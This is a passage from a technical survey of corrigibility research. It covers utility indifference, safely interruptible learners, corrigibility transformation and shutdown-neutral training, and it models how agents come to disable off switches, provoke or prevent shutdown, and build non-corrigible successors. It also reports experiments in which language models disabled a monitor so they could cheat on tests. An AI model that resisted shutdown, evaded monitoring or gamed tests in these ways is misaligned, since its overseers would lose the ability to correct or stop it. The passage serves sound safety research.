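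Thorstad also argues that we learn little about an agent by rearranging its values, because the agent acts on the values it has. Someone who helps an old lady across the road could have robbed or blackmailed her instead, but the number of such alternatives doesn't make that person's decent values a matter of luck. Turner and colleagues accept that designers try to specify good goals, but reply that it may be hard to find goals that don't reward harmful power-seeking.

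These objections concern which goals agents will have, and they would apply even to agents that never made mistakes. Suppose 90 per cent of agents have goals that favour avoiding shutdown, and every agent acts against its goals 10 per cent of the time. Then 82 per cent avoid shutdown. With two options, logit noise can pull this share towards a half but never below it. If only 8 per cent of agents have such goals, the same error rate means about 16 per cent avoid shutdown. Changing the assumption about goals can therefore reverse the prediction that most agents avoid shutdown, while this kind of noise only weakens it.

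Even a firm preference for keeping options open may not make an agent want power over people. In Thorstad's account, Gallow argues that disempowering humanity could close off options by leaving an agent with fewer others to interact with. An agent can also be biased towards keeping its options open without being biased towards making them as secure as possible. On this view, showing that agents will seek power in a harmful sense requires further assumptions about what they want.

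*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) defends a limited version of the prediction. It accepts that in many situations no suitable measure of power ranks an agent's options, so the general usefulness of power doesn't help to predict what the agent will do. It argues that the prediction is more informative if agents could gain absolute or nearly absolute power. If an agent valued such power far more than its other options, the margin would be large compared with β, and noise would rarely stop the agent from taking it.

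## Corrigibility by exact indifference

Agents resist shutdown because they expect to get more from staying on, so a designer could try to make shutdown and staying on equally valuable to them. *Utility indifference* (Armstrong, 2010) describes a person watching an AI, ready to detonate explosives that would destroy it. An AI that planned to misbehave would normally take control of the detonator first. If it valued being destroyed exactly as much as succeeding, taking control would only complicate its plan. The designer doesn't need to understand what the AI wants, because the method only corrects the utility of outcomes in which the explosives go off.

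### Compensation for shutdown

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) studies this idea in a three-step model. The agent takes an action a, the programmers either press a shutdown button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. The agent should shut down if the button is pressed, do nothing to prevent or cause a press, build only successors that also obey the button, and otherwise pursue its normal goal.

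Let U_N be the utility function for the normal goal, and U_S one that rewards shutting down. An agent that simply switches from U_N to U_S after a press will usually care whether the press happens. Soares and colleagues prove that if shutdown is worth too little, the agent will pay to prevent a press. If it is worth too much, the agent will pay to cause one, perhaps by doing deliberate harm to alarm the programmers. They therefore consider adding a compensation term f:

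- without a press, U = U_N
- after a press, U = U_S + f(a), where f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a]

Suppose the warehouse robot expects 10 from normal work and 2 from shutting down. Then the compensation f is 8, and the robot gets 10 on average whether or not someone presses the button. The compensation doesn't depend on what the robot does after the press, so shutting down is still its best response. Before the press, it acts exactly as if it pursued its normal goal and believed that nobody would press the button. It won't give up anything, however small, to change the chance of a press.

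The compensation must change whenever the robot's prospects do. *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important*, which reprints explanations from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, notes that a fixed balance between the two goals works only for a moment. If a setback cut the value of normal work to 7 and the compensation stayed at 8, the robot would gain 3 by causing its own shutdown. With β = 1 and no penalty for pressing the button, it would press it 95 per cent of the time.

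### What noise does to the tie

Now suppose the supervisor is about to press the robot's switch, and the robot can disable it first without losing any utility. With exact compensation, both choices are worth 10, so under logit noise the robot disables the switch half the time, however small β is. If it had ten independent chances to disable the switch, the probability that it would never do so is less than one in a thousand.

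Small errors in the compensation make the result depend on β. The table gives the probability, calculated from the logit formula, that the robot disables its switch.

| β | Compensation 0.05 too low | Exact compensation | Compensation 0.05 too high |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 51% | 50% | 49% |
| 0.1 | 62% | 50% | 38% |
| 0.01 | 99.3% | 50% | 0.7% |

The error is only half a per cent of the value of normal work, but if the compensation is too low, more precise robots disable their switches more often, and the most precise one does so almost every time. Deliberately setting the compensation too high does not solve this, because the robot would then have the same incentive to press the switch itself.

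Such errors can arise even if the designer calculates accurately. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, point out that the compensation must use the agent's own model of the world, even where that model is wrong. A designer who used the true values instead would break the tie. Armstrong also warns that if the agent becomes certain of a press, calculating the compensation means dividing zero by zero, because it depends on the average value of impossible outcomes.

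The robot's future mistakes can also break the tie between staying on and shutting down. Armstrong and O'Rourke's compensation for a change of goal uses the best value the agent could have achieved under its old goal. Suppose a robot will choose between tasks worth 10 and 9 if it stays on, with β = 1/3. It will choose the worse task about 5 per cent of the time, so staying on is worth about 9.95. If the compensation makes shutdown worth 10, a robot that foresees these mistakes will prefer shutdown.

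Soares and colleagues note that approximate compensation may be enough if interfering with the button is costly. If interference costs c and lowers the chance of shutdown by d, the robot should leave the button alone as long as the compensation falls short by less than c/d. For example, if interference costs 0.1 and prevents a 20 per cent chance of shutdown, the shortfall can be anything below 0.5. But even with exact compensation, leaving the button alone is better by only 0.1, which hardly restrains a robot with β = 1.

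In a naive version of indifference, the compensation matches the utility the robot expects once it has reached the place where the button works, so the robot may still have a reason to take another route. In Carey's example, it accepts shutdown only because the other route would give it slightly less utility.

The agent may also be able to delete the compensation rule. Armstrong and O'Rourke acknowledge that it would neither gain nor lose by doing so, and suggest adding to the compensation a small fraction of the value the agent expects under its new goal, so that it does slightly better by keeping the rule. If that value is 10 and the fraction is 1 per cent, the margin is again only 0.1. A larger fraction would protect the rule better, but would also give the agent more reason to prepare for its new goal in advance, which the compensation was supposed to prevent.

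Removing a bad incentive can also leave only a weak incentive to do the right thing. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's main example, a robot at a concert gives wristbands to people who look old enough to drink, and later gets a reward of 1 for each drink it serves to someone wearing one, so it gives everyone a wristband. Compensation removes this incentive. The robot's only remaining reason to judge ages correctly is that it loses 1 if a human finds a mistake, but humans check only 1 per cent of people.

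People's looks match their age two-thirds of the time, so the robot loses 1/300 on average by giving a wristband to someone who looks adult and 2/300 by refusing. With a β of only 0.01, it makes the worse choice, refusing, 42 per cent of the time.

### Failures without any noise

Soares and colleagues found two serious failures that occur even when the compensation is exact and the agent chooses perfectly. The first concerns successors. Suppose an agent is writing software for heavy machinery, and making the machines obey the shutdown button would lower normal utility by 0.01. If the agent skips this work and someone presses the button, U_S will be 1,000 lower, but the compensation will be 1,000 higher. The agent therefore skips the work to avoid losing the 0.01.

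Here too, a more precise agent is more dangerous. At β = 1, it still does the work almost half the time, but at β = 0.001 it does so less than once in 20,000 times.

In the second failure, the agent tries to "manage the news". Suppose its normal goal is worth 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, it expects a value of 5. It could instead build an arm that presses the shutdown button whenever the coin lands tails. Then the button goes unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so the expected value without a press is 10. The compensation raises the value after a press to 10 as well, so the agent expects 10 either way and builds the arm. An agent that can't reach its button might instead commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that the programmers press the button.

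This incentive is much harder to disturb than the tie. With β = 1, the agent builds the arm 99.3 per cent of the time. If the arm fails with probability q, building it is worth 10/(1 + q), which is more than 5 unless the arm always fails.

Soares and colleagues thought counterfactual reasoning might fix the second failure. The agent would consider what would have happened without a press, instead of conditioning on there being no press. They considered the first failure harder to fix because it comes from the compensation itself.

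### Learning to ignore interruptions

An agent that learns by trial and error can learn to avoid interruptions because they lower its rewards. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how to prevent this. In one of its examples, adapted to the warehouse, the robot earns 0.9 an hour indoors and 1 an hour outdoors. With a discount factor of 0.5, working indoors forever is worth 1.8 and working outdoors forever is worth 2. But if humans interrupt at least half of its outdoor hours after the first, and it earns nothing in the interrupted hours, working outdoors is worth at most 1.75. A robot that learns this will stay indoors, where nobody interrupts it.

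Whether the robot learns this depends on how it updates its estimates. Q-learning and Sarsa, two standard algorithms, both estimate the value of every action in every state. After each action, they move its estimate towards a target:

- Q-learning: the reward + γ × the highest estimate in the next state
- Sarsa: the reward + γ × the estimate for the action the agent actually takes next

When a human forces the robot to stop working, Sarsa uses the forced action in its target, so the robot learns that going outdoors leads to interruptions. Q-learning uses the best available action regardless of what the robot was forced to do, so its estimate for working outdoors still approaches 2. Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa by replacing the forced action in the target with one sampled from the policy the agent would have followed without the interruption.

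*Causal Machine Learning* (2022) also reports that a version of Sarsa that learns from the modified action tries to disable its off switch, while the version that learns from the agent's chosen action ignores the modification. According to *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), policy-gradient methods, which adjust behaviour directly towards higher rewards, have the same problem as ordinary Sarsa. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (2021) extends the analysis to other kinds of interference and to evolution strategies.

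These results require decision noise. An agent that never tried an action that seemed inferior might never discover that its estimate of that action was wrong. Orseau and Armstrong's agent therefore takes a random action with probability ε, which shrinks towards zero slowly enough that the agent still tries every action in every state infinitely often.

Interruptions could prevent this exploration, so the agent must also ignore some of them. Let θ be the probability that an interruption takes effect once a human has pressed the button. After n visits to a state, the proof allows

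ε = c/√n and θ = 1 − c′/√n,

where c and c′ are constants between 0 and 1. The chance of a random action that nobody interrupts is then at least cc′/n. The sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … grows without limit, so such actions never stop happening. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n, their product would shrink like 1/n², whose sum is finite, and the proof would fail.

With c′ = 1, the agent ignores 10 per cent of button presses after 100 visits and 1 per cent after 10,000. If humans pressed the button on every visit, it would ignore about 200 of the first 10,000 presses. Under another schedule in the paper, which uses the logarithm of the total number of steps, the agent could still ignore 7 per cent of presses after a million steps. These rates may be acceptable for routine pauses, but not for a button that prevents disasters.

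The proof also assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other, which excludes irreversible states such as permanent shutdown. Orseau and Armstrong prove a weaker result, about long-run averages, for an idealised agent that can learn in any deterministic computable environment.

A Q-learning agent can still be exactly indifferent between disabling the switch and leaving it alone if disabling it takes no time or effort, because the agent's estimates don't account for interruptions. If disabling the switch requires a detour, the agent strictly prefers to leave it alone.

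### Interrupting several learners

An agent can also learn from interruptions of other agents. *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) describes two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam, in the front car, often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is too close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow closely, and Adam can no longer brake safely even when there is snow on the road.

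El Mhamdi and colleagues require that interruptions neither prevent exploration nor change what an agent learns from a given situation and action. Q-learning meets this standard if every agent sees what all the others do, but not if each sees only its own actions. Suppose two agents get a reward of 1 for choosing the same action and 0 otherwise. If humans keep forcing the second agent to choose action 1, the first learns that action 0 rarely earns a reward, although it would earn one if the second agent were free to choose it too.

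One solution is to tell every agent when an interruption has happened, so that they can all discard that step. This works if interruptions depend only on the current situation and the agents' actions. If humans marked a step as interrupted only after seeing a bad result, the agents would discard those steps and learn that the bad result never happens.

The schedule must also be slower when there are more agents, because they may all have to explore at the same moment without interruption. For m agents, the printed schedule replaces √n with the mth root of n, but the argument requires the 2mth root, which gives Orseau and Armstrong's schedule when m is 1. With the 2mth root, ten agents and c′ = 1, each agent would still ignore 63 per cent of interruptions after 10,000 visits. The logarithmic schedule works for any number of agents. El Mhamdi and colleagues note that both schedules allow for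 an operator who tries to interrupt every agent at every step, so faster schedules may work in practice.

### A strict preference for accepting updates

*Corrigibility Transformation* (Hudson, 2026) replaces indifference with a strict preference. Its method modifies almost any goal so that an agent with that goal accepts changes, including shutdown, that people request through approved channels.

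1. With every action, the agent can refuse updates at no cost, so it has no reason to spend anything on preventing them in other ways.
2. A new goal scores each action by how well it would serve the original goal if the agent refused updates. The score is the same whether or not the agent actually refuses them.
3. The agent gets a bonus δ for accepting updates.

If Q is the predicted value of taking an action and refusing an update, the agent gets Q for refusing and Q + δ for accepting. It receives this reward before the action takes effect and cares about nothing that happens later, so it has no reason to protect its future rewards from the update.

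The agent prefers accepting by a margin of exactly δ. Errors in the prediction Q don't affect this margin, because the same prediction appears on both sides, whereas any error in Soares and colleagues' compensation breaks their tie. The agent gets the bonus for being willing to accept an update, whether or not anyone sends one, so a large bonus gives it no reason to provoke updates. A designer could therefore set δ at 10β, and under logit noise the agent would refuse updates in about one decision in 22,000. People could repeat a request that it had refused by mistake, as long as the channel still worked.

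The arm in the coin example no longer helps, because the agent assumes in its prediction that it would refuse the shutdown. For successors, Hudson gives every agent that the first one creates the same choice to refuse updates, and adds a penalty for creating agents that don't accept updates. The penalty must exceed any possible gain from creating such an agent, and under noise it should exceed that gain by several β. The designer also has to know which actions create such agents.

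The bonus doesn't discourage the agent from interfering with the channel itself. Hudson acknowledges that the agent has no strict reason to avoid actions that prevent updates without lowering its expected utility, and advises designers to make sure interference lowers it at least slightly. Under logit noise, such a small loss would hardly make interference less likely.

In one of Hudson's experiments, an agent on a grid receives a reward of 32 for reaching a target, with a discount factor of 0.95. It must cross a tile that triggers a shutdown request 90 per cent of the time, unless it first presses a button to disable the tile. If the target is ten steps away and pressing the button adds two more, the detour reduces the discounted reward by about 1.9. With β = 1, the agent would take the detour about 13 per cent of the time. Hudson used a bonus of 8, so an agent with the same noise would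 refuse an update only about three times in 10,000.

If the agent predicts that an attempt to refuse has more than about an 11 per cent chance of failing, the detour to disable the tile becomes the better choice, because the agent's score depends on how well it would do by refusing.

In the experiment, Hudson trained 64 agents with the transformed goal and 64 with each of four alternatives. When the tile was active, 89 to 92 per cent of the agents with the transformed goal accepted shutdown, close to the 90 per cent expected to receive a request. Fewer than 10 per cent did so under any alternative, and most agents that had no option to refuse learned to disable the tile. In tests, agents always took the action they rated highest, so these results don't show how logit noise would affect the agents.

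Agents in a second experiment earned rewards for picking fruit. Some of the unripe fruit triggered an update that would make them pick only ripe fruit. Agents with the transformed goal accepted an update in 95 to 98 per cent of tests. A large direct reward for updates worked almost as well when fruit was plentiful, but the acceptance rate fell to 74 per cent when fruit was scarce.

Hudson also gave three language models coding tasks whose tests they could pass only by cheating. Hudson told them that a monitor would read their reasoning and shut them down if it caught them planning to cheat. When the models could disable the monitor, they did so in 73 per cent of attempts, but the rate fell to 1 per cent with a prompt describing the transformed goal. With that prompt, one of the models, Kimi-K2.5, still disabled the monitor in 2 of its 64 attempts. The prompt included an instruction to act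 as though they would disable the monitor "but without actually disabling the monitor", so the result shows mainly that the models followed an instruction. It is weak evidence of how agents trained on the transformed reward would behave.

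## Agents with no preference about how long they run

Utility indifference makes shutdown and staying on exactly equal in value, so a small error can break the tie. Thornley proposes an agent that has no preference between the two, however their values change. The agent should have preferences only between trajectories of the same length, where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent, from when it starts until someone shuts it down. For example, it may prefer a two-hour life in which it sorts 200 parcels to one in which it sorts 100, but it should have no preference between either of these and any one-hour life.

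### Gaps and ties

To sweeten an option is to make it slightly better. If an agent is indifferent between two options, sweetening either one makes the agent prefer it. If the agent has a preferential gap between them, sweetening one can still leave the agent without a preference.

Suppose a customer picks at random between pistachio and mint ice cream, and also between pistachio and mint with chocolate chips, but always picks mint with chips over plain mint. The customer has a preferential gap between pistachio and mint. No utility function fits these choices, because pistachio would need the same utility as both kinds of mint, while mint with chips would need a higher utility than plain mint. Economists call such preferences incomplete. *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice* (Thornley, Roman and colleagues, 2025) notes that the main shutdown theorems assume complete preferences,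 so they don't apply to an agent with preferential gaps.

Adding raisins to the mint might give the customer a preference, but in the proposal no change is large enough to give the agent a preference between lives of different lengths. An extra 0.05 for staying on, which broke the exact tie, leaves this agent without a preference, and so does an extra 50.

### From lifespans to shutdown

Thornley argues that an agent can pick at random between short and long lives without picking at random whether to resist shutdown, because outside the laboratory no action fixes how long the agent will run. Resisting might give it a 99 per cent chance of a longer life and allowing shutdown a 1 per cent chance, but both lengths are possible either way. Each action is therefore a lottery over the same lengths, and the agent can have preferences between such lotteries. The argument that it will allow shutdown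 has four steps.

1. The agent has no preference between lives of different lengths. Given some consistency conditions, it also has no preference between lotteries that lead to different lengths.
2. A competent agent doesn't pay to make one result likelier than another if it has no preference between them. A customer who would accept any flavour doesn't bribe the ice cream seller to rig a wheel that picks one at random.
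3. The agent therefore won't pay to change its chances of running for different lengths of time. Thornley calls such an agent neutral.
4. Resisting shutdown has a cost. For every way of resisting, some way of allowing shutdown is better at one or more lengths and no worse at any other. A neutral agent therefore allows shutdown.

Thornley illustrates this with an agent that cares only about making paperclips. The table shows how many it makes in each case, with the chance of each run length in brackets.

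| | Early shutdown | Late shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| Allow shutdown | 1 (90%) | 3 (10%) |
| Resist | 0 (10%) | 2 (90%) |

Resisting shutdown produces 1.8 paperclips on average and allowing it produces 1.2, so an ordinary agent resists. A neutral agent compares the options separately for each length of time it might run. Resisting produces one fewer paperclip at either length, so the neutral agent allows shutdown, even though nobody intended it to value paperclips.

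A neutral agent can also ignore how often the supervisor makes mistakes. The ordinary warehouse robot covers its switch if the supervisor presses it more than one time in nine. For a neutral robot, working is worth 1 if she presses the switch and 10 if she doesn't, while covering the switch is worth 0 if she presses it and 9 if she doesn't. Working is better by 1 in both cases, so her error rate doesn't affect the robot's choice.

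This assumes the cover leaves at least a tiny chance of shutdown. If the robot were certain the cover could never fail, the two actions would no longer lead to the same possible lengths, and it might choose between them at random. Thornley argues that a competent agent never gives a possible length a probability of zero, because no later evidence could then change its mind.

### How much resistance must cost

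Resisting shutdown almost always takes some time, energy or computing power that an agent could have used to pursue its goals. The resulting loss of utility may be small, and under logit noise the chance of resisting depends on its size. With β = 0.1, a neutral agent choosing between resisting and allowing shutdown resists about 27 per cent of the time if resisting lowers its utility by 0.1 at every run length, and 0.7 per cent of the time if the loss is 0.5. If there is no loss, the agent resists half the time.

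The agent is more likely to allow shutdown than to resist at any β, as long as resisting lowers its utility. For it to allow shutdown 99 per cent of the time, resisting must lower its utility by at least 4.6β. For an ordinary agent, that loss would also have to outweigh everything it could gain by staying on.

The more chances an agent has to disable its switch, the more utility it must lose by doing so to keep the total risk low. If an agent with β = 0.1 has 100 independent chances to disable its switch permanently, the loss must be about 0.92 to keep the total risk below 1 per cent.

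To make resisting shutdown less attractive, Thornley suggests that designers train agents to dislike it, or promise to stop cooperating with any agent that resists. For an agent that never makes mistakes, even a weak dislike is enough if it applies in every case. A noisy agent needs a dislike several times as large as β.

Training might also leave some preference for staying on. Suppose a robot gives a weight of δ to ordinary expected utility and 1 − δ to the neutral comparison. If resisting would gain it G by the ordinary calculation and cost it c by the neutral one, it should allow shutdown while

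δ < c/(c + G).

If the warehouse supervisor is certain to press an open switch, G is 8 and c is 1, so δ can be at most 11 per cent. If fitting the cover lowers the agent's payoff by only 0.1, the limit falls to 1.1 per cent.

Sometimes an agent can resist shutdown without giving anything up. For example, it might build a paperclip factory on top of its off switch simply because that is the best site. Thornley proposes providing several separate ways to shut the agent down. An agent might also take surviving an act of resistance as a sign that it is powerful and can expect to make more paperclips. Thornley expects this to matter less as the agent learns how powerful it is, while resisting would still use up resources it could spend on making paperclips.

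Like an agent with exact compensation, a neutral agent can try to manage the news. Suppose a coin toss decides its prospects. After heads, it earns 2 and certainly runs for longer. After tails, it has an 80 per cent chance of early shutdown, and it earns 2 if it is shut down early and 5 if it keeps running. Before the toss, it can build a machine that would cut the chance of early shutdown after tails to 20 per cent. Its average earnings in longer lives would then rise from 2.5 to 3.33, because more of those lives would follow tails, while its earnings in shorter lives would stay at 2.

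If the agent gives both lengths equal weight, it builds the machine unless the utility lost in building it exceeds about 0.42. At a loss of 1, it should refuse, and with β = 0.1 it would build the machine only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

### Rewarding variety

Ordinary training rewards an agent for finding the best action and repeating it. Thornley and Roman's group instead reduced the reward when an agent repeated a trajectory length, a method they called Discounted Reward for Same-Length Trajectories (DReST).

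The agent plays many rounds in the same small grid of squares. In one example, a round lasts four moves, but the agent can step on a button that adds four more. It can reach a coin worth 2 in a short round and a coin worth 3 in a long one. In round i, its reward for collecting a coin worth c is

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m.

Here a is the number of earlier rounds with the same length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most coins the agent could have collected at that length. λ is a constant between 0 and 1, such as 0.9. Dividing by m stops the agent from favouring long rounds just because they offer more coins. The exponent compares how often the agent has chosen this length with how often it would have chosen it if it had picked every length equally often.

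With two lengths and λ = 0.9, repeating the first round's length multiplies the second reward by about 0.95, while switching multiplies it by about 1.05. The agent can't remember earlier rounds, so it can't simply alternate, and it does best to choose at random. Suppose it always collects as much as it can. Its expected total over 32 rounds is then:

| Split between the two lengths | Total reward |
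|---|---|
| 100/0 | 15.9 |
| 90/10 | 22.9 |
| 60/40 | 32.2 |
| 50/50 | 32.7 |

Thornley and colleagues measure usefulness and neutrality. Usefulness is the share of coin value the agent collects, out of what is available at the length it chose. Neutrality is the entropy, in bits, of its choice of length. With two lengths, a 50/50 split scores 1 and a 90/10 split scores 0.47. They prove that any policy that maximises the DReST reward over more than one round has the highest possible score on both measures.

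A 60/40 split between lengths loses less than 2 per cent of the total reward, so the agent has little incentive to make a nearly even split more even. This may not matter much, because, as Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026) note in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, the argument about shutdown still applies to an uneven split as long as the agent's choice of length is substantially random.

### From gridworlds to language models

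Thornley and Roman's group trained simple agents that stored a separate policy for each situation, using 2,048 series of 64 rounds each. The agents learned to vary the length of their rounds, and they learned to collect coins effectively only slightly more slowly than agents with an ordinary reward. But each agent trained in a single grid, so the experiment didn't show whether the behaviour would carry over to a new one.

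Cullen and colleagues tested this with neural networks. They trained agents on 976 grids and tested them on 200 grids with different underlying designs. They used two standard training algorithms, PPO and A2C, and repeated each experiment with five random seeds.

| Algorithm and reward | Usefulness | Neutrality |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, ordinary | 0.667 | 0 |
| PPO, DReST | 0.742 | 0.747 |
| A2C, ordinary | 0.635 | 0 |
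| A2C, DReST | 0.742 | 0.769 |

The ordinary agents were more useful on the training grids, but the DReST agents did better on the new ones. Cullen and colleagues suggest that acting randomly stopped the DReST agents from fitting the training grids too closely. An agent that chose the same split in every grid would need a split of about 79/21 to score 0.75 for Neutrality. An average of 0.75 could also include some grids where the agent nearly always chooses the same length.

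The task was also turned into multiple-choice questions for a small language model, Llama-3.2-3B. In 1,000 test questions, the model trained with an ordinary reward always chose the longer run with the more valuable coin. The model trained with DReST chose the best short run 564 times and the best long run 436 times, so it never chose a worse option of either length.

In a further test with 100 questions, a model could raise its expected reward by influencing a human overseer, but doing so lowered its reward at each run length. The ordinary model did this 91 per cent of the time and the DReST model 47 per cent. The DReST result is weak evidence of neutrality, because a model that had only learned to answer two-option questions at random would score about the same.

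A later version of *Towards shutdownable agents* describes a better test. The researchers trained two larger language models on choices between fixed lifespans, then gave them 500 questions about actions that changed the chances of each lifespan instead of fixing it. In every question, influencing shutdown raised the expected score but lowered the score at each length. The table shows the results before and after DReST training.

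| | Qwen3-8B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Average probability of influencing shutdown | 62% → 30% | 42% → 23% |
| Questions where this was the likeliest answer | 59% → 0.6% | 53% → 0% |

Qwen's average fell well below 50 per cent and Llama's moved further away from it, whereas a general increase in randomness would have moved both towards 50 per cent. The models had trained only on definite lifespans, so the results support Thornley's prediction that having no preference about how long they run leads agents to avoid giving anything up to change it.

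How the models choose their answers still makes a large difference. They would influence shutdown in fewer than 1 per cent of cases if they always gave their most likely answer, but in 23 to 30 per cent if they sampled answers according to their probabilities. Under logit noise, the averages for sampling correspond to margins of only about 0.9β for Qwen and 1.2β for Llama.

The researchers also varied the consequences of influencing shutdown. Qwen favoured it when it improved the score at each length, was nearly indifferent when it carried no penalty, and weakly avoided it when it was worse in every way. Llama tended not to influence shutdown even when doing so improved the score at each length. It may therefore have learned partly to avoid affecting shutdown at all, which is safer in this test but isn't what the theory predicts.

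### Designed randomness and ordinary noise

Thornley and Roman's group define preferences by an agent's behavior. An agent prefers one option to another if it would always choose the first, and lacks a preference if it would choose between them at random. Read strictly, this definition means that an agent with logit noise has no preferences, because it is never certain to choose either option. Thornley's earlier definition of preference as reliable choice allows for rare mistakes, but a noisy agent with a weak preference can still look like one that lacks a preference.

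A tester can tell them apart by sweetening one option, which means adding a bonus to it. Suppose an agent is choosing between a short life and a long one of equal value, and the tester sweetens the long one. The table shows how often the agent then chooses the long life.

| Bonus | Indifferent, β = 0.1 | Indifferent, β = 1 | Preferential gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 73% | 52% | 50% |
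| 1 | 99.995% | 73% | 50% |
| 10 | 100% | 99.995% | 50% |

A tester learns almost nothing from a bonus much smaller than β, and so needs one several times larger than β. This matters for safety because an indifferent but noisy agent may seem neutral when little is at stake but reliably resist shutdown when staying on becomes valuable.

An agent that chose everything at random would also stay at 50 per cent, so the tester must check that the agent reliably chooses the better of two lives of the same length. Cullen's small language model passes both checks to some extent. The coin in the longer life was always worth 1 to 25 more, yet the model chose that life less than half the time. Noise that favours more valuable coins can't produce this result. The model also never chose a worse life over a better one of the same length.

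### The price of ignoring length

Thorstad objects that an agent often should prefer a longer life, because it can do more good with the extra time. If a short round offers a coin worth 2 and a long one a coin worth 4, an agent that always presses the button to lengthen the round collects 4, while one that splits its choices evenly collects 3 on average. Both score 1 for Usefulness, because that measure compares each round only with others of the same length. If the long round's coin were worth 100, the even split would collect 51 on average. With two lengths, an agent that splits evenly always gets, on average, at least half of what the better length offers, but the amount it can lose has no upper limit.

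Thorstad compares such an agent to someone who reasons that, whether or not they go to jail, they will be better off if they haven't paid their taxes. This person overlooks that paying taxes makes jail less likely. Thornley answers that this kind of comparison depends on a preference the agent doesn't have. The taxpayer would rather pay and stay free than keep the money and go to jail, but a neutral agent doesn't prefer a longer life to a shorter one. This shows that the agent is consistent by its own standards, though its users may still want it to run longer.

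The agent would choose randomly between lengths mainly in training. In use, it would choose between lotteries with the same possible lengths, and Thornley argues that it could then act like someone who is certain they can't change their chance of dying. Such a person still makes long-term investments. Under a stronger version of neutrality, the agent gives each length a fixed weight and maximises the weighted sum of its expected utilities at each length. If longer runs have enough weight, it will give up $1 now to earn $3 later. Errors in these weights could make it invest badly, but resisting shutdown in a way that lowers expected utility at every length is still worse than not resisting under any positive weights.

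The loss can still be severe. Suppose an agent can work for $1 or steal $2, and it will earn another $100 if it avoids early shutdown. Its chance of early shutdown is 1 per cent if it works and 99 per cent if it steals. Working earns $100 on average and stealing earns $3, but a neutral agent steals because stealing earns it an extra dollar whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley accepts this as a drawback and replies that people could shut the agent down and retrain it to dislike stealing. That works if the harm is small enough to repair, but it doesn't prevent the first theft.

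### Utility maximisers by another name

Critics on AI safety forums doubt that an agent can keep incomplete preferences without exposing itself to bad trades. Suppose someone prefers mint ice cream with chips to plain mint, but has no preference between pistachio and either of them. They might swap mint with chips for pistachio, then pistachio for plain mint, and end up with something worse than they started with. If they accept each swap with probability one half, this happens a quarter of the time. An agent might therefore complete its preferences to protect itself, and so acquire a preference about shutdown.

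Thornley replies that the agent can instead follow a rule against choosing any option worse than one it has already turned down. This blocks the second swap and leaves the gaps in its preferences in place. The rule makes the agent's choice depend on what happened earlier, which some philosophers consider irrational, but a designer only needs to know whether an agent can follow the rule.

The critics respond that an agent following such a rule is equivalent to an expected-utility maximiser with preferences over whole histories, including the offers it has refused. Thornley agrees that one can describe any agent this way, but denies that this means the agent will resist shutdown. Resistance depends on whether the agent will give something up to change how long it runs, and describing its choices as preferences over histories doesn't give it a reason to do so.

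A more practical criticism is that a neutral agent might build agents that aren't neutral. One critic imagines an agent that could create an ordinary paperclip maker with 55,000 keystrokes or a neutral one with 99,000. It might choose the ordinary one because that takes less work, and the ordinary one could then resist shutdown. Thornley accepts that neutrality alone doesn't rule this out, but points out that copying itself would be easier than building either, and the copies would be neutral too. A neutral agent also wouldn't give up anything to avoid shutdown by hiding what it was building, so people would have a better chance of noticing.

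## Corrigibility by ranked objectives with safety margins

A neutral agent allows shutdown because resisting would leave it worse off, and designers may not control by how much. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) instead proposes rewarding an assistant directly for waiting for human approval, by a margin the designer chooses.

The assistant plays the partially observable off-switch game, with the added ability to send the human messages. It can disable the switch and act, propose an action and wait for approval, or switch itself off. Its reward combines five objectives, from the most to the least important:

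1. Deference: +1 for waiting, and −1 for acting without approval or switching itself off.
2. Switch access: 0 if the assistant's choice doesn't affect whether the off switch will work, and as low as −1 if it does.
3. Truthfulness: +1 if everything it tells the human is true, and −1 otherwise.
4. Low impact: 0 if its choice leaves a chosen set of measures, such as how easily people could switch it off, where inaction would have left them, and as low as −1 otherwise.
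5. The task: the ordinary value of the result, between −B and B.

Nayebi calls this ranking lexicographic. In a strictly lexicographic ranking, a lower objective matters only when all the higher ones are exactly tied. Noisy estimates almost never tie, so such an assistant would hardly ever consider its task. Nayebi's assistant instead multiplies each objective by a weight, from α₁ for deference down to α₅ for the task, and adds the results. The weights must decrease, with gaps large enough to make three margins positive:

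- for waiting: Δ₁ = 2α₁ − 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- for telling the truth: Δ₂ = 2α₃ − α₄ − 2Bα₅
- for avoiding impact: Δ₃ = cα₄ − 2Bα₅

Here c is the size of the mildest possible impact penalty, which is at most 1. If B and c are both 1, weights of 7, 5, 4, 3 and 1 give margins of 1, 3 and 1. If c is only 0.01, the weight on low impact must be more than 200 times Bα₅. For such cases, Nayebi suggests rounding small penalties up or ignoring those below a threshold.

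### Why the assistant waits

The single-round proof compares two plans. One sometimes acts without approval or switches the assistant off, and the other is the same except that it waits in those cases.

With the weights above, waiting earns 7 for deference and leaves the switch alone. At worst, the assistant also sends a false message, has the greatest possible impact and gets the worst task result, totaling 7 − 4 − 3 − 1 = −1. If it doesn't wait, it gets −7 for deference. At best, it is then truthful, has no impact and gets the best task result, totaling −7 + 4 + 1 = −2. The worst case of waiting therefore beats the best case of not waiting by exactly Δ₁.

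The human's error rate doesn't appear in this comparison. In the original off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its plan stops waiting if there is any chance the human will wrongly reject the plan. Nayebi's assistant waits even for a human who answers at random, because its reward for waiting doesn't depend on her answer.

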